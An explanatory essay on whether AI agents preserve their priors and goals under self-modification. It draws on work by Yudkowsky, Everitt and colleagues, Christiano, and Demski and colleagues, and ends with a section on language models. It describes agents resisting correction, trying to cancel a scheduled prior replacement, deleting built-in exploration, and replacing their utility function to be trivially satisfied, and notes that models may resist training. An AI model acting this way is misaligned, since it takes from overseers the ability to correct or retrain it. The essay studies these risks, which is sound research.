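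In all these experiments, people decided what to change. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, considers an AI that makes such decisions for itself. If it is bad at poker, it will probably get better as it improves its general abilities. But if it has the wrong values, it will use those values to judge every possible change, and so it will keep them, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Yudkowsky thinks priors are similar by default, because a Bayesian AI would give its copies the same prior, or an updated version of it. A bad prior therefore needn't correct itself as the AI becomes more capable.

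As in the no-regret argument, the reason is that a coherent agent expects its own credences to be the most accurate. Suppose an AI has the stubborn prior that treats a coin as if it had already landed heads 9,000 times and tails 1,000 times. The AI is designing a successor to predict the coin. It expects a successor with different credences to be less accurate, so it will pass on its own prior. The successor may be much better at mathematics, but it will be just as slow to learn that the coin is fair.

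Enough tosses would correct this prior, but some faults are harder to correct with evidence. Yudkowsky's example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and threatens an enormous harm. If the AI assigns a probability of one in a trillion to refusal causing 10¹⁵ deaths, it expects 1,000 deaths from refusing, so it pays. Learning more physics would not necessarily make it stop paying.

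### When an agent would modify itself

In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems will generally try to preserve their goals. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a version of this for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a definite gain. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) removes that restriction and shows that the result depends on how the agent evaluates its future.

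They imagine an AI that gets utility from winning at chess and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. What it does depends on which of three kinds of agent it is:

- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. It makes the replacement, since it will then be perfectly satisfied whatever happens on the board.
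- An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now, whatever it changes. It is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts what its modified self would do. It sees that it would stop trying to win, and leaves its utility function alone.

The realistic agent values an action, including any modification that comes with it, at

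E[u(next step) + γ × (value of what the modified agent does afterwards)],

where u is its present utility function, which it also uses to calculate the value in brackets, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches.

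The agents in this proof can change their policies and utility functions but not their beliefs. The theorem still has a consequence for priors, because a new prior affects the world mainly by changing the agent's policy. Consider an AI that diagnoses the disease in the doctors' example. Its prior is 0.01, it treats patients when its credence in illness is above 0.6, and it can reset its prior to 0.10. If it always decides after exactly three test results, it would treat only patients with three positives under either prior, so it has no objection to the change. If it decides after two, a patient with two positives gets a credence of 0.45 under the current prior and 0.90 under the new one, so it would treat that patient only under the new prior. It refuses the change because, by its current prior, treating such patients would be a mistake.

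The distinction between realistic and hedonistic agents also has a counterpart for credences. When the farmer's credence in water is 0.8, she expects certainty to be less accurate than her current credence. But if she were certain, she would expect her inaccuracy to be 0. An agent that judged its future credences by those credences would make itself certain of something, whether or not it was true. The stability of priors therefore depends on the agent evaluating changes with its present credences.

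Other parts of the result do not carry over. The result doesn't limit changes in credence that don't affect the agent's actions. It also assumes that the rest of the world doesn't respond to the modification, so it doesn't cover a being that pays agents for having a particular credence. Finally, the agent has to know what each modification will do. An AI that planned to train one belief into its successor might not foresee that the successor would also start to believe in Harry Potter.

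Everitt and colleagues warn that realistic agents resist correction if their original utility function was wrong. These agents may also remove any tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility as judged by their own beliefs. This makes the dogmatic priors that Leike and Hutter constructed even harder to fix, since an agent that can rewrite itself would have reason to delete any exploration its designers built in.

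### Deferring to people's priors

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agrees in a comment on Yudkowsky's article that bad priors won't fix themselves. But he thinks designers could build a system to defer to human judgement, including the judgements people would make after reflection, instead of finding the right prior in advance. The system would treat its first prior as provisional and switch to the one people would endorse. Christiano finds this much more promising, partly because designers already need similar techniques to make an AI defer to human values.

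How the designers build in the deference matters. Suppose they schedule a replacement, so that the AI uses its own prior for a year and then receives a better one. Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent's utility function changes as it learns. A realistic agent will want to stop the learning, because it uses its present function to judge the later one. The AI could similarly use its own prior to judge the better one and try to cancel the replacement.

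The designers could avoid this by making deference part of the provisional prior:

P(H | people would on reflection give H a credence of x) = x.

If the diagnostic AI then learned that people would, on reflection, give illness a credence of 0.90 after two positive results, it would move from 0.45 to 0.90 by ordinary conditionalization. It would welcome this information because, like any conditionalizing agent, it would expect evidence to improve its accuracy.

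The provisional prior still determines how the AI works out what people would endorse. If the AI starts out almost certain that they would endorse its prior, even strong evidence to the contrary may hardly change its view. Christiano's proposal reduces the number of things that designers have to get right, but they still need a prior that lets the AI learn about human judgement. He doubts that a provisional prior would lead to disaster in the meantime, because he sees no compelling example of such a failure that ordinary safety measures wouldn't already have to prevent. This is a judgement about likely failures, which the theory of conditionalization doesn't settle.

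### Trusting a successor

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust generally enough to cover both self-modification and deference. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. Trust is relative to a set of possible modifications, and the two agents may be the same agent at different times. An AI that trusts people in this sense doesn't interfere when they decide to retrain it, and people who are justified in trusting an AI have no reason to wish they had built it differently.

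They sketch proofs that some updateless agents trust themselves. The simplest proof concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, in a world that responds only to its outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification then has exactly the same value as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This is a first step towards the theorem that Demski has said is missing, but they find it unsatisfying because the agent has already settled everything its later self will do.

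Real agents usually have to trust successors whose choices they can't predict. Demski and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that chooses one action at a time. It knows how its later self will make decisions, but not what it will decide. Their proof needs the strong assumptions that each self-modification can change only one response and that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it knew that choice. They compare such an estimate to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

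Both proofs evaluate the earlier and later agents by the same prior, so they give an agent no general reason to trust a successor with a different one. The agent might still trust a successor whose prior would lead to the same choices, like the diagnostic AI that always waits for three results.

An agent with limited computing power has a better reason to want its prior changed. Demski and colleagues call the prior of such an agent "terrible", because its early credences can be almost anything until it has had time to think. They would like the agent to act on its later conclusions unless there is a good reason not to. In their example, Omega uses a biased coin for a counterfactual mugging and lets the agent see some practice tosses first. If Omega rewards the agent for what it would do after the tosses it saw, the agent should use them to decide whether to pay. If the reward depends on what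 the agent would do on average across all the practice tosses it might have seen, it should ignore the ones it saw. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to extend this to what an agent learns by thinking.

### Systems without a single prior

Yudkowsky's argument is about an agent that uses one prior to evaluate all its possible successors. Current language models don't fit this description well, because their answers in separate conversations often can't come from a single set of credences. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* describes them as having a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs.

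If someone asked the model that learned the inverse-cube law to write physics solutions for training a new model, it might pass the law on. If they asked it to check a textbook that presented both that law and the correct one, it might remove the false law. Its prior would then be neither stable nor reliably self-correcting. The outcome would depend on how people set the task, so a good prior could be lost too.

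One part of the argument does seem to apply to these models. When Slocum and colleagues changed a model's belief, the model usually defended the new one and showed little sign of wanting the old one back. A system can use its current standards to reject criticism of them, even if it acquired them recently. But how a model behaves after a change is little evidence of whether it would try to prevent one. Wang and colleagues report that models often express discomfort when asked about being taught false knowledge. Such answers are weak evidence of what a model would do, although Jose and Stastny think increasingly capable models may resist training. Wang and colleagues also worry that if models come to expect people to alter models' beliefs routinely, the models will have less reason to believe what people tell them. That would make it harder to get models to defer to human judgement.

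The stability argument may fit future systems better. Nutter and colleagues cite earlier research showing that more capable models have more consistent preferences. If the same is true of their credences, a capable system could come to have something like a single prior and a reason to preserve it. Engineers would then do better to replace a bad prior before the system becomes that coherent. But early changes may not last. Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and colleagues, who found that when a model is trained early on documents about alignment, the effects often do not survive later training.
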